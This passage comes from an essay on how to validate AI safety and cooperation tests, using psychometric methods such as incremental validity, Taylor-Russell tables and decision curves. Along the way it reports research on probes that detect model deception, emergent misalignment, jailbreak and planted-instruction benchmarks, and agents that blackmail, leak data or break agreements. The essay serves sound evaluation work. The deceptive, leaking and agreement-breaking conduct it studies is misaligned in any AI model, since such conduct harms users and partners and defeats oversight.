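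Most safety tests for AI models start from a description of what to measure, followed by scenarios or prompts written to fit it. The results can depend heavily on who writes those scenarios or prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five such tests on 13 open models. All five drew their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud, but their results for privacy, political campaigning and hate were not directly comparable, apparently because sharing a category name did not define the category well enough.

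The test that OpenAI's simulated deployment outperformed is closer to keying, since the company chose prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues also used this test to forecast actual rates of disallowed content, by fitting the relation between its results and the actual rates in earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate for six of nine kinds of disallowed content.

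Selecting prompts by past failure can make a new agent look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose a company runs an agent once on each of 1,000 prompts, and the agent has a 10% chance of breaking an agreement on each. The company keeps the 100 or so prompts on which the agent failed. If the same agent runs on those prompts again, it will fail on only about 10. A new agent that is no better would therefore appear to have cut failures by 90%. The company should rerun the old agent on the selected prompts before comparing it with the new one.

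Other researchers select items by how well they reproduce the score on a longer test. They use item response theory, which estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates test-takers. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) cut the number of items by a factor of about 100 on some safety tests. The shorter test saves money, but it won't predict conduct unless the long test does.

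*Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of models that process audio, did use an outside criterion, users' satisfaction. Scores on 100 selected items predicted satisfaction with a correlation of .978, compared with .949 for the full set of 15,964. The researchers predicted each model's result from the other models, which guards against some shrinkage. The difference between the two correlations is small, though, and satisfaction is a different criterion from misconduct. A model that flatters users might score well on satisfaction.

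### Detectors fitted to known deception

Developers can also build a key from a model's internal signals. A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers fit a probe to examples labelled honest or deceptive, then test whether it detects deception in other settings. Its AUC there shows how well the key transfers, but not how well it would forecast later conduct, because the probe classifies replies the model has already given.

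*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. For nine of the sets, a probe fitted to part of the set had an AUC of at least .993 on the rest. A general probe, fitted while the model was instructed to act as an honest or a deceptive person, averaged only .689 across the ten sets and fell to .374 on one, which is worse than chance. Testing a key on new cases from the same source can therefore make it look far more useful than it is.

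The team then built probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing. Picking the best of these for each set after seeing the results raised the average to .797. A single probe that the team chose using separate cases averaged .721. The differences between probes were partly real, because the probe that did best on one half of a set also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

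Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to supply something like the explanation that Rothstein and colleagues demanded. Their probe, fitted to role-played deception in one small model, had AUCs of .874, .706 and .606 on three other datasets. They then split the model's activations into 100 components and had another AI model judge, from examples, which ones seemed to reflect deception in general. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised the AUC from .706 to .881 on the second dataset and from .606 to .662 on the third. The components the original probe had relied on most transferred no better than the full set, so in this case choosing components by explanation worked better than choosing them by fit to the first sample.

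Training on many kinds of deception also seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 varied conversations and found that the probes transferred well to agents carrying out hidden tasks.

The work closest to forecasting concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful material makes it misbehave more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one internal feature became active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, before tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment. Researchers had found the feature by comparing the original models with versions that were already misaligned, which is a form of keying.

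*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) began instead with the explanation that the effects of bad training spread by similarity. This predicts a smaller effect on prompts that the original model represents very differently from the training data. The researchers measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model, then compared it with the model's behavior after training. More distant prompts produced less misbehavior in all twelve settings.

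### Too few models and too few outcomes

Rothstein and colleagues had more than 80 supervisors for every question in their original pool. Studies of AI often have fewer models than items. Jung and colleagues, for example, tested 17 models.

With very few models, an item can separate the good from the bad perfectly by chance, so perfect separation is weak evidence that the item is useful. Suppose the company has records for six models, three of which often break agreements. If each model answers a yes-or-no item at random, the chance that the answers separate the three bad models from the three good ones is 2 in 64. Of 200 worthless items, about six would separate them. Item response theory doesn't solve this problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that when an item splits the observed models perfectly, the estimate of how sharply it separates them doesn't converge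 to a finite value.

If the company built its several hundred agents on only six models, a key may identify which model an agent was built on instead of how cooperative it is. It would then predict well for new agents built on those six models but fail for agents built on a seventh. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that predictions from selected tests were less accurate for model families that were not used in the selection. The company should therefore reserve all the agents built on some of its models for the final check.

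More agents won't help much if the outcome is rare. If only three agents have committed a serious breach, the key will pick out whatever those three have in common, such as the week the company deployed them. Until it has more cases, the company would do better to write its items from a definition of cooperation and save the recorded breaches for testing the finished score. Testing one score takes one comparison instead of 200, so a good result is much less likely to be luck.

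## What a disposition measure adds to a measure of ability

The company's finished score might predict broken agreements and still be a waste of money if tests the company already runs predict them just as well. Developers routinely measure how capable their models are. Suppose more capable agents keep more agreements because they make fewer mistakes, and also do better on the cooperation test because they understand the questions better. The cooperation test could then have a respectable validity coefficient without improving on predictions from the capability tests. The company needs to know the cooperation test's incremental validity, which is how much accuracy it adds to predictions from other measures.

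### How overlap limits the gain

Let r1 be the validity of the ability test, r2 the validity of the cooperation test, and r12 the correlation between the two tests (their overlap). With all scores standardized, the part of the cooperation score that ability can't predict is the score minus r12 times the ability score. This part has a variance of 1 − r12² and correlates with conduct at

(r2 − r1·r12) / √(1 − r12²).

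Because it is unrelated to ability, its squared correlation simply adds to r1². If R is the correlation between conduct and the best weighted sum of the two scores, then

R² = r1² + (r2 − r1·r12)² / (1 − r12²) = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²).

The table shows what different cooperation tests would add to an ability test with a validity of .31.

| Validity of the cooperation test | Overlap with ability | R | Gain |
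|---|---|---|---|
| .31 | 0 | .44 | .13 |
| .31 | .40 | .37 | .06 |
| .31 | .80 | .33 | .02 |
| .15 | 0 | .34 | .03 |
| .25 | .80 | .31 | 0 |

How much a disposition test adds to an ability test depends as much on the overlap between them as on the disposition test's validity. A test with a validity of .15 and no overlap adds more than one with a validity of .30 and an overlap of .80. The last test in the table adds nothing because its overlap with ability accounts for all of its validity of .25 (the ability test's validity of .31 × the overlap of .80).

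### Gains in hiring

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) calculated how well a test of cognitive ability would predict job performance when paired with each of 18 other selection methods. The ability test alone had a validity of .51. These are some of their results.

| Added method | Validity alone | Overlap with ability | R for the pair | Gain |
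|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | .41 | 0 | .65 | .14 |
| Work sample | .54 | .38 | .63 | .12 |
| Structured interview | .51 | .30 | .63 | .12 |
| Conscientiousness test | .31 | 0 | .60 | .09 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .48 | .58 | .07 |

Of the 18 methods, integrity tests gave the largest gain in validity when added to an ability test. Job knowledge tests were more valid on their own but gave half the gain, because people who score well on ability tests also tend to know more about the job.

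These figures include the old corrections for range restriction. With the revised validity of .31 for both ability and integrity tests, the two together have a validity of .44. The gain from adding the integrity test is .13, almost the same as before, but this is now a 41% improvement over the ability test alone instead of 27%. Sackett and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of studies from this century that found a validity of only .23 for ability tests, which would raise the gain to .16.

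But integrity tests may no longer add the most to an ability test. If structured interviews still correlate .30 with ability, then with their revised validity of .42 they add .15 to the validity of an ability test that has a validity of .31. Integrity tests would add only .03 if their validity for job performance is .15, as Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimated.

The value of an ability test also depends on what an employer already uses. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of a set of six tests with and without its ability test. Dropping the ability test lowered validity from .66 to .46 on the old estimates, but only from .61 to .56 on the new ones.

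On the revised figures, situational judgment tests have a validity of .26 and add less than integrity tests do. By the formula, adding them to an ability test with a validity of .31 gives a combined validity of .35 for "should" questions and .37 for "would" questions. The figure is higher for "would" questions because they overlap less with ability. McDaniel and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis also found only small gains over ability alone and over ability and personality together.

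The formula that combines Sackett and colleagues' six tests gives the situational judgment test a weight of −.13. If two applicants had the same scores on the other five, it would favor the one who did worse on the situational judgment test. Employers shouldn't prefer low scorers for that reason, but the negative weight suggests that the other tests already cover nearly everything useful in this one.

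### Safety tests and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that many tests of AI safety had the same problem. For each of 26 chat models, it combined scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variance in the test scores. It then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each of a range of safety tests, where higher meant safer.

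| Safety test | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations in everyday situations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | .33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −.50 |
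| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −.67 |

A developer could improve its results on the first three tests just by training a bigger model, then present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". They suggest that ethics tests correlate with capability when they measure moral knowledge but not when they measure what models tend to do, though they warn against relying on this distinction without checking. For example, one set of questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates with capability at .77 and another at −.37.

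However, overlap is only part of the formula. Ren and colleagues did not compare any of the tests with later conduct, so they could not calculate incremental validity. A safety test that is unrelated to capability may measure a separate disposition, or it may measure nothing.

Later studies have mostly found little connection between capability and safe behavior. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of unsafe tendencies in agents, safety correlated at about .10 with a popular ranking of models by general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

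Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, came closer to measuring incremental validity. They ran up to 22 models through several agent-safety tests and two knowledge tests, then compared the scores with results on three separate tasks. The first row of the table shows how well knowledge predicted each result, and the other rows show how well each safety test predicted it after controlling for knowledge.

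| Predictor | Completing retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | .60 | −.44 | .08 |
| Recognizing harmless agent behavior (R-Judge) | −.09 | .37 | −.11 |
| Ignoring instructions planted in tool results (InjecAgent) | .16 | .28 | .21 |
| Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | −.23 | .13 | .72 |

Among the safety tests, only the .72 result for AgentHarm and the jailbreak task is clearly distinguishable from chance. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and their agreement is weak evidence that AgentHarm can predict other misconduct.

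The smaller correlations may still be real. With about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about .62 or more. Samples this small can also produce strong patterns by chance. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18 (.02). The correlation between knowledge and blackmail weakened from −.44 to −.16 when the sample grew to 40 models.

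Low ability can also be mistaken for a good disposition. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, but it had the second-lowest score on a hard science test, so its safety score could partly reflect low ability.

A test can separate disposition from ability by having software do part of the task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model needed information from each other to complete their tasks, and they lost nothing by sharing it. When software answered every request, OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it was able to do the work. When software made the requests and the copies only had to share what they knew, o3 reached 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 80% and 91% in the same two conditions, in that order.

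However, the method does not cleanly separate ability from disposition. The smaller o3-mini reached 50% with no help but only 17% when software made the requests, so automating the requests must have changed how the agents behaved, as well as showing how willing they were to share.

### Too much or too little of a disposition

The calculations so far assume that a higher score on a disposition test always means better conduct. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption suits abilities but not dispositions, which it calls propensities. Suppose a model can have $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, $15. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Similarly, an agent that grants every supplier's request for more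 time may be too cooperative to be useful.

Each test item therefore has an "ideal band" of propensity, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. If θ is the model's propensity, the probability that it succeeds on the item is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The first σ term is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. The slope a determines how sharply the probability of success falls at the limits of the band, and is steeper for narrow bands. The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. If the upper limit is infinite, the second term equals 1 and the formula becomes a standard item response model for ability, in which more ability always raises the probability of success.

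In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the researchers' rule for setting the slope and a starting value of 1, a model at −1 always succeeds. The probability of success is about 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3.

The researchers wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 estimated the ideal band for each question. They then used system prompts to push 12 models towards one extreme or the other, in seven steps. In most cases the measured propensity correlated with the prompted level at .9 or more, but two models barely responded to prompts about introversion.

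To test incremental validity, the team trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right. The classifier used 18 ratings of the abilities each question required, either alone or with ratings of the propensities the question called for. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding the rating for the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUC by about .02.

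The team repeated the comparison with 12 models on six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities, including questions from the LSAT and SAT. When the classifier had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the propensity ratings raised the AUC by only .0015 (p = .38). When it was tested on a benchmark it had not seen, the ratings raised the AUC by .019 (p = .0068), with gains for 10 of the 12 models. Propensities may matter more on unseen benchmarks because the classifier can't rely on patterns learned from similar questions.

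This is evidence that information about propensities can improve forecasts, but the outcome being predicted was task success, not misconduct, and an agent can complete its task by breaking an agreement. The classifier also used ratings of the questions rather than the models' measured propensities. It predicted which questions a model would fail, whereas the company wants to know which agents will behave badly.

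### The baselines a cooperation test should beat

Developers already have capability scores, so a cooperation test should predict conduct better than those scores do. It should also predict better than the assumption that a new model will behave like the previous one. That assumption can be hard to beat, and Williams and colleagues did not beat it on average with their simulation.

The previous model can also be a very poor guide to how much the next one cooperates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. These are some of the cooperation rates he reports for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

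| Model family | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

If each model's rate were used to forecast its successor's, the average error would be 23 percentage points. For Anthropic's four larger models, whose rates were all between 69.0% and 71.5%, the error would be at most 2.5 points. Affonso also found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. The company should therefore check that its test predicts better than the developer's name alone.

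A trivial rule can be a useful baseline. In R-Judge, models label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score .69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

The company could build one forecast from capability, the previous model's rate and the developer, and a second that also includes the cooperation score. It should then compare their accuracy on agents it did not use to build either forecast. If the cooperation score raised validity from .31 to .44, records for just over 70 agents would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If it raised validity only to .35, the company would need about 270 agents for the same chance. These agents should be built on many different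 models.

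## What a modest validity coefficient is worth in a decision

The validity coefficient alone doesn't show whether a test that raises it from .31 to .35 is worth paying for. The test's value also depends on how many candidates would do well anyway, how selective the company can be, and how much hiring mistakes cost.

### How many of those selected will be suitable

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell asked what share of the people an employer selects will turn out to be suitable. personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, part of the documentation for a software package, sets out their model. It needs the test's validity, the base rate (here, the share of all candidates who are suitable) and the selection ratio, which is the share of candidates the employer selects. The model assumes that scores and performance jointly follow a normal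 distribution. If x is the lowest score the employer accepts and y is the lowest suitable performance,

share of those selected who are suitable = P(score ≥ x and performance ≥ y) / P(score ≥ x).

When half of all candidates are suitable and the employer selects half, the cutoffs for test score and suitability are both at the average. The chance that a candidate is above both is then 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, which is .2985 for a validity of .30. Dividing this by .50, the proportion selected, shows that .597 of those selected are suitable. This matches the earlier approximation of 60% and is about 10 percentage points better than choosing at random.

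The same test can be worth more or less than this. The following results all assume a validity of .30.

| Suitable among all candidates | Suitable among the top half | Suitable among the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% |

A modest test helps an employer who hires only a small share of applicants much more than one who has to hire half of them. When 90% of candidates are already suitable, the test can raise that share only slightly, but hiring the top-scoring tenth would still cut the share of unsuitable hires from 10% to 3%.

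### Putting the gain in money

The Taylor-Russell model counts a barely adequate employee and an outstanding one as equally suitable. The Brogden-Cronbach-Gleser formula, which Hubert Brogden introduced in 1949 and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser extended in 1965, instead values every difference in performance:

gain = N × T × r × SD × z − C.

N is the number of people selected, T is the number of years they stay, r is the test's validity, z is the average standardized test score of those selected, SD is the yearly money value of one standard deviation of performance, and C is the cost of testing. Multiplying r by z gives the expected performance of those selected, in standard deviations above the average candidate. The other terms convert that performance gain into money.

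personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility* works through an employer that hires the top 20% of applicants, whose average score is 1.40. It hires 100 people for three years with a test whose validity is .35. If a standard deviation of performance is worth $50,000 a year and testing costs $75,000, the gain is

100 × 3 × .35 × $50,000 × 1.40 − $75,000 = $7.3 million.

Critics have argued that such figures are inflated. The formula compares the test with hiring at random, but most employers already use reference checks or interviews. If these have a validity of .20, the new test adds only .15, and the gain falls by 58% to $3.1 million. personnelSelectionUtility cites Sturman's 2000 finding of an average reduction of 59% across published analyses.

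The monetary value of a standard deviation in job performance is also uncertain. In one method, supervisors estimate what an employee at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of performance is worth. Another method uses 40% of the average salary. The first tends to give values about 1.8 times as large, so the estimated gain before costs is larger by the same factor.

In *Utility Analysis*, Cabrera and Raju describe another criticism, John Boudreau's point that the formula ignores taxes, the extra costs that come with higher output, and the lower present value of future money. In an example with a 30% profit margin, 25% tax, 8% discounting and a shrinking workforce, personnelSelectionUtility calculates a gain of only $579,000 over the existing method across four years. Boudreau also showed that estimates can rise when an employer uses the test on new applicants every year. However, *Utility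 Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes* reports that allowing for several criteria and outcomes greatly reduces the estimates.

These large figures may not persuade managers. Latham and Whyte (1994), in *The Futility of Utility Analysis*, found that 143 experienced managers were less willing to adopt a valid selection procedure after seeing an estimate of its substantial financial benefits. The estimate again reduced support in a second experiment, in which an expert explained the analysis and answered questions. The expert later suggested that managers had felt pressured by a sales pitch.

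The effect has not held up well, though. Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998) failed to replicate it in the two studies in *Is utility really futile?*, which had 145 and 186 participants. In *Utility analysis*, an experiment published by Emerald, 185 managers were largely indifferent to the size of the dollar estimate. Money figures therefore seem more likely to have little influence on managers than to reliably put them off. A company would do better to report a range for the gain and show which assumptions it depends on.

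### When the harm is rare

Suppose 2% of the company's agents will commit a serious breach, such as passing a supplier's confidential data to a rival. The company flags the 10% of agents with the worst scores on its cooperation test. Assume that worse scores correlate at .30 with a stronger underlying tendency to commit a breach, and that the 2% of agents with the strongest tendency commit one. The Taylor-Russell model then gives these results for 10,000 agents.

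| | Serious breach | No serious breach | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 144 | 8,856 | 9,000 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The test catches 28% of the agents that will commit a serious breach, and 94% of the agents it flags are false alarms. It is still informative, because flagged agents are 3.5 times as likely to commit a serious breach as those that pass. Its AUC would be about .70, similar to that of many risk tools used in criminal justice.

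Passing the test lowers an individual agent's risk only slightly, from 2% to 1.6%. To lower it to 0.2% while flagging the same number of agents, the company would need a test with an underlying correlation of about .85, far above anything tests of people have achieved.

The .30 in this example is not the correlation the company would observe if it compared scores with a yes-or-no record of serious breaches. Such a record hides most of the differences in tendency between agents. With a base rate p of .02, the observed correlation would be

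.30 × h / √(p(1 − p)) = .30 × .0484 / .14 = .10,

where h is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff for a serious breach. An observed correlation of .30 with so rare an outcome would therefore indicate a much better test than the one in the table. Anyone who uses a validity coefficient to predict rare harm needs to know which kind of correlation it is.

### The cost of misses and false alarms

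Whether 944 false alarms are too many depends on what the company does with the flagged agents. It may accept that many to catch 56 serious breaches if an engineer spends ten minutes checking each flagged agent, but it may not if it scraps them all.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a way to include these costs. It starts with a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which someone would act. For example, a doctor who would perform up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If t is the threshold,

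net benefit = share correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × t / (1 − t).

Both shares are fractions of everyone tested. Net benefit is measured in correct detections, so a value of .03 is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A test is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of both acting on everyone and acting on no one.

The table applies this to the company's 10,000 agents, where acting means reviewing an agent by hand. The columns differ in how many unnecessary reviews the company considers as bad as one missed breach, and each entry is the net benefit, measured in breaches caught.

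| Strategy | 10 reviews | 30 reviews | 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review no agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review flagged agents | −38 | 25 | 47 |
| Review all agents | −780 | −127 | 102 |

With this cutoff, the test is the best option only if a missed breach is between about 17 and 62 times as bad as an unnecessary review. The company should review no agents if a miss is less serious than that, and all of them if it is more serious. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each strategy over a range of thresholds, so people who weigh the two errors differently can each see which strategy suits them. If the test gave well-calibrated probabilities, the company could also move the cutoff to match how it weighs the errors.

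### Choosing a model and certifying one

Suppose the company now has to choose one of two AI models to run all its agents. Among the models it might use, breach rates average 200 per 100,000 agreements, with a standard deviation of 50. The cooperation test has a validity of .30 across models. If rates and scores follow a normal distribution, the better-scoring of two models will also have the lower breach rate with a probability of

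1/2 + arcsin(.30)/π = .597.

This is only slightly better than a coin toss. But if the models are otherwise equally good, the company should still pick the better scorer. The higher of two scores is on average .56 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected breach rate falls by .30 × .56 × 50, or about 8 per 100,000. Tossing a coin would be the better choice only if the test cost more than those breaches.

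To certify a model, the company has to compare it with a fixed limit instead of another model. Suppose an acceptable model breaks no more than 150 agreements per 100,000. About 16% of models meet this limit. A model that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected rate of 185, and the standard deviation around that forecast is 50 × √(1 − .30²) = 48. The good score therefore raises its chance of meeting the limit from 16% to 23%, but the model probably still breaks too many agreements. Choosing it over a worse-scoring model would be sensible, even though both are probably unacceptable.

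OpenAI's simulated deployments are also better evidence for comparing models than for certifying them. Across all the kinds of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues tracked, when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But their worst forecast of a rate was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI also ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data, but they still identified the better model more often than chance. With an error that large, a true rate of 150 would be forecast as 61 or 366. Someone outside the company could therefore use public data to help choose between models, but not to certify that one meets a limit of 150.

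### Small effects and millions of actions

In psychology, the usual argument for taking small correlations seriously is that their effects add up. Funder and Ozer suggest treating a reliably estimated correlation of .05 as very small for explaining single events but potentially important in the fairly short run. They call .10 small and .20 medium. In one of their examples, taking aspirin after a heart attack correlated only .03 with avoiding another, which implied 85 fewer attacks among 10,845 people.

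Primbs et al. (2022) object that a similar argument by other researchers could become a "blanket justification" for treating any small effect as important. Funder and Ozer themselves accept that effects don't always accumulate. For instance, people get used to a repeated stimulus and stop responding. The losses from broken agreements can simply be added together if each is about the same size and no breach affects the next. If a supplier leaves after the first breach, an agent's tendency to break a second agreement with it no longer matters. But if news of the breach spreads, the company could lose many other agreements.

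When the harm from breaches adds up across agreements, even a weak test is valuable for choosing a model that will be used at scale. The expected reduction of about 8 breaches per 100,000 agreements amounts to roughly 850 fewer breaches over ten million. The company has to test each model only once, so the cost of testing need not rise with the number of agreements.

But the better-scoring model would still be expected to break about 19,000 of the ten million agreements. There is also a 40% chance that the company picked the worse model, which would then handle every agreement. An employer that hires 100 people makes some good choices and some bad ones, which partly cancel out, but a company that uses one model for everything has no other choices to offset a bad one.

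Scale matters most when a single failure would be a disaster. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance of at least one failure in n uses as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where each p is the chance of failure in one use. If every p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million uses and more than 99.99% over ten million.

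Ordinary testing can't rule out failures this rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not the rate itself. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. After 2,000 clean runs the limit is .0015, or 1,500 failures per million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean runs that resemble real use.

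Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures with less testing. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model refuses almost every time. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so they fit a line to the ten highest (on a transformed scale) and extend it. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful as a warning, but not to certify that a model meets a strict limit. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use.

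These calculations concern failures that someone has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The method gives an upper limit on this chance after every test, and developers can stop whenever the limit is low enough without invalidating the statistical guarantee. The basic version requires test tasks that match real use and a reliable way to recognize failures, though the researchers extend it to some cases where these conditions don't hold. The company must still choose the limit based on the scale of use. If it stops testing when the limit reaches one in 1,000, a million negotiations could still include about 1,000 with kinds of failure it has never seen.

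## How the interests of those who run a study affect its results

Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the corrected validity of integrity tests for job performance averaged .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by other researchers. If half of all applicants are suitable and an employer hires the top-scoring half, 59% of those hired will be suitable at a validity of .27 and 54% at .12. The company would be in a similar position to these employers if it considered buying a cooperation test and the vendor's own study reported a validity of .27.

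Interests can produce a gap like this in several ways:

- Money: a publisher that sells more tests when validity is high has a reason to choose favorable workplaces, criteria or analyses.
- Attachment: a researcher who has spent years on a tool may interpret unclear results in its favor, even with nothing to sell.
- Selective publication: disappointing studies may never appear, so the published average is too high even if every published study is sound.
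- Pressure on the scorer: the person who assigns the scores may lean towards the side that pays, which distorts the data before anyone analyzes them.

Another, innocent explanation, usually called fidelity, is that a tool may really work better in its developers' studies, because they know it well, train its users carefully and follow the manual. The Dutch probation services' faulty version of OxRec shows how badly a tool can work elsewhere.

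Harris and colleagues, replying for the publishers, objected to the implication that publishers produce biased research and reported errors in how the meta-analysis had recorded past results. Van Iddekinge and colleagues responded in part by describing their attempts to get the original studies from their critics.

Leaving out unpublished studies can make a test look much more valid than it is. Suppose a test's true correlation with performance is .12, and its publisher runs many studies of 100 people but releases only those with a statistically significant positive result. It would release about 22% of them, with an average correlation of .25. If each study had 1,000 people, it would release nearly all of them, and the average would be .12. Researchers can therefore look for signs of missing studies by checking whether small studies report higher validities than large ones, though small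 studies can also differ in other ways. This check requires the size and result of every study, so the company should request these from any vendor, along with a list of unpublished studies.

### Designers who validate their own risk tools

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, looked for a similar gap in studies of nine common risk tools. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a person who offended had been rated moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for a person who did not offend. It averaged 6.22 when a designer of the tool was an author of the study (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 otherwise (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool rates 40% of non-offenders moderate or high risk, a ratio of 3.08 means it gives those ratings to 67% of offenders, and a ratio of 6.22 means it gives them to 81%.

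Some of this gap may come from comparing different tools. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' studies, and none of those tested the Level of Service Inventory-Revised or the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which together account for about a third of the independent samples. The PCL-R was designed to measure personality, not to predict offending. Singh and colleagues adjusted for type of offense and for participants' age and ethnicity, but not for the tool. After these adjustments, the estimated effect was no smaller but was less certain (p = .08). When they counted moderate-risk people as low risk, they found no clear effect (p = .31).

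They also found the effect only in peer-reviewed journals, which would fit selective publication. But only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals, too few to tell whether the effect is absent there. Neither the scorers' training nor their agreement with each other seemed to explain the effect, which counts against the fidelity explanation, but this evidence is weak because the studies reported training for only 37 of the 104 samples.

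In 25 of the 83 studies, an author had designed or translated the tool. None of the 25 papers included a statement saying so, although 6 of the 16 journals asked authors to declare conflicts of interest. Some authors may have made declarations that the journals did not print.

Singh and colleagues also summarize three earlier analyses, which disagree. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008) found that scores on three actuarial scales had an average correlation with reoffending of .37 in studies by the scales' designers and .28 in other studies. But they included only published studies, and some of the samples overlapped. Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2010) added unpublished studies for two of the scales, removed the overlap, and found similar AUCs for designers and outsiders. A 2008 thesis by Guy also found similar AUCs for the two groups.

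These researchers had interests of their own. Harris, Rice and Quinsey helped design the two scales they examined, and designers of other risk tools supervised Guy's thesis. Fazel, who found the larger effect, has helped develop OxRec and FoVOx, which compete with some of the tools in his review.

I think an authorship effect probably exists but is smaller than a doubling of the odds ratio. A parole board should in any case expect the accuracy found in independent studies, because it is unlikely to use a tool as carefully as its designers do. If less careful use explains the gap, better training could close some of it.

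### An experiment on who pays the expert

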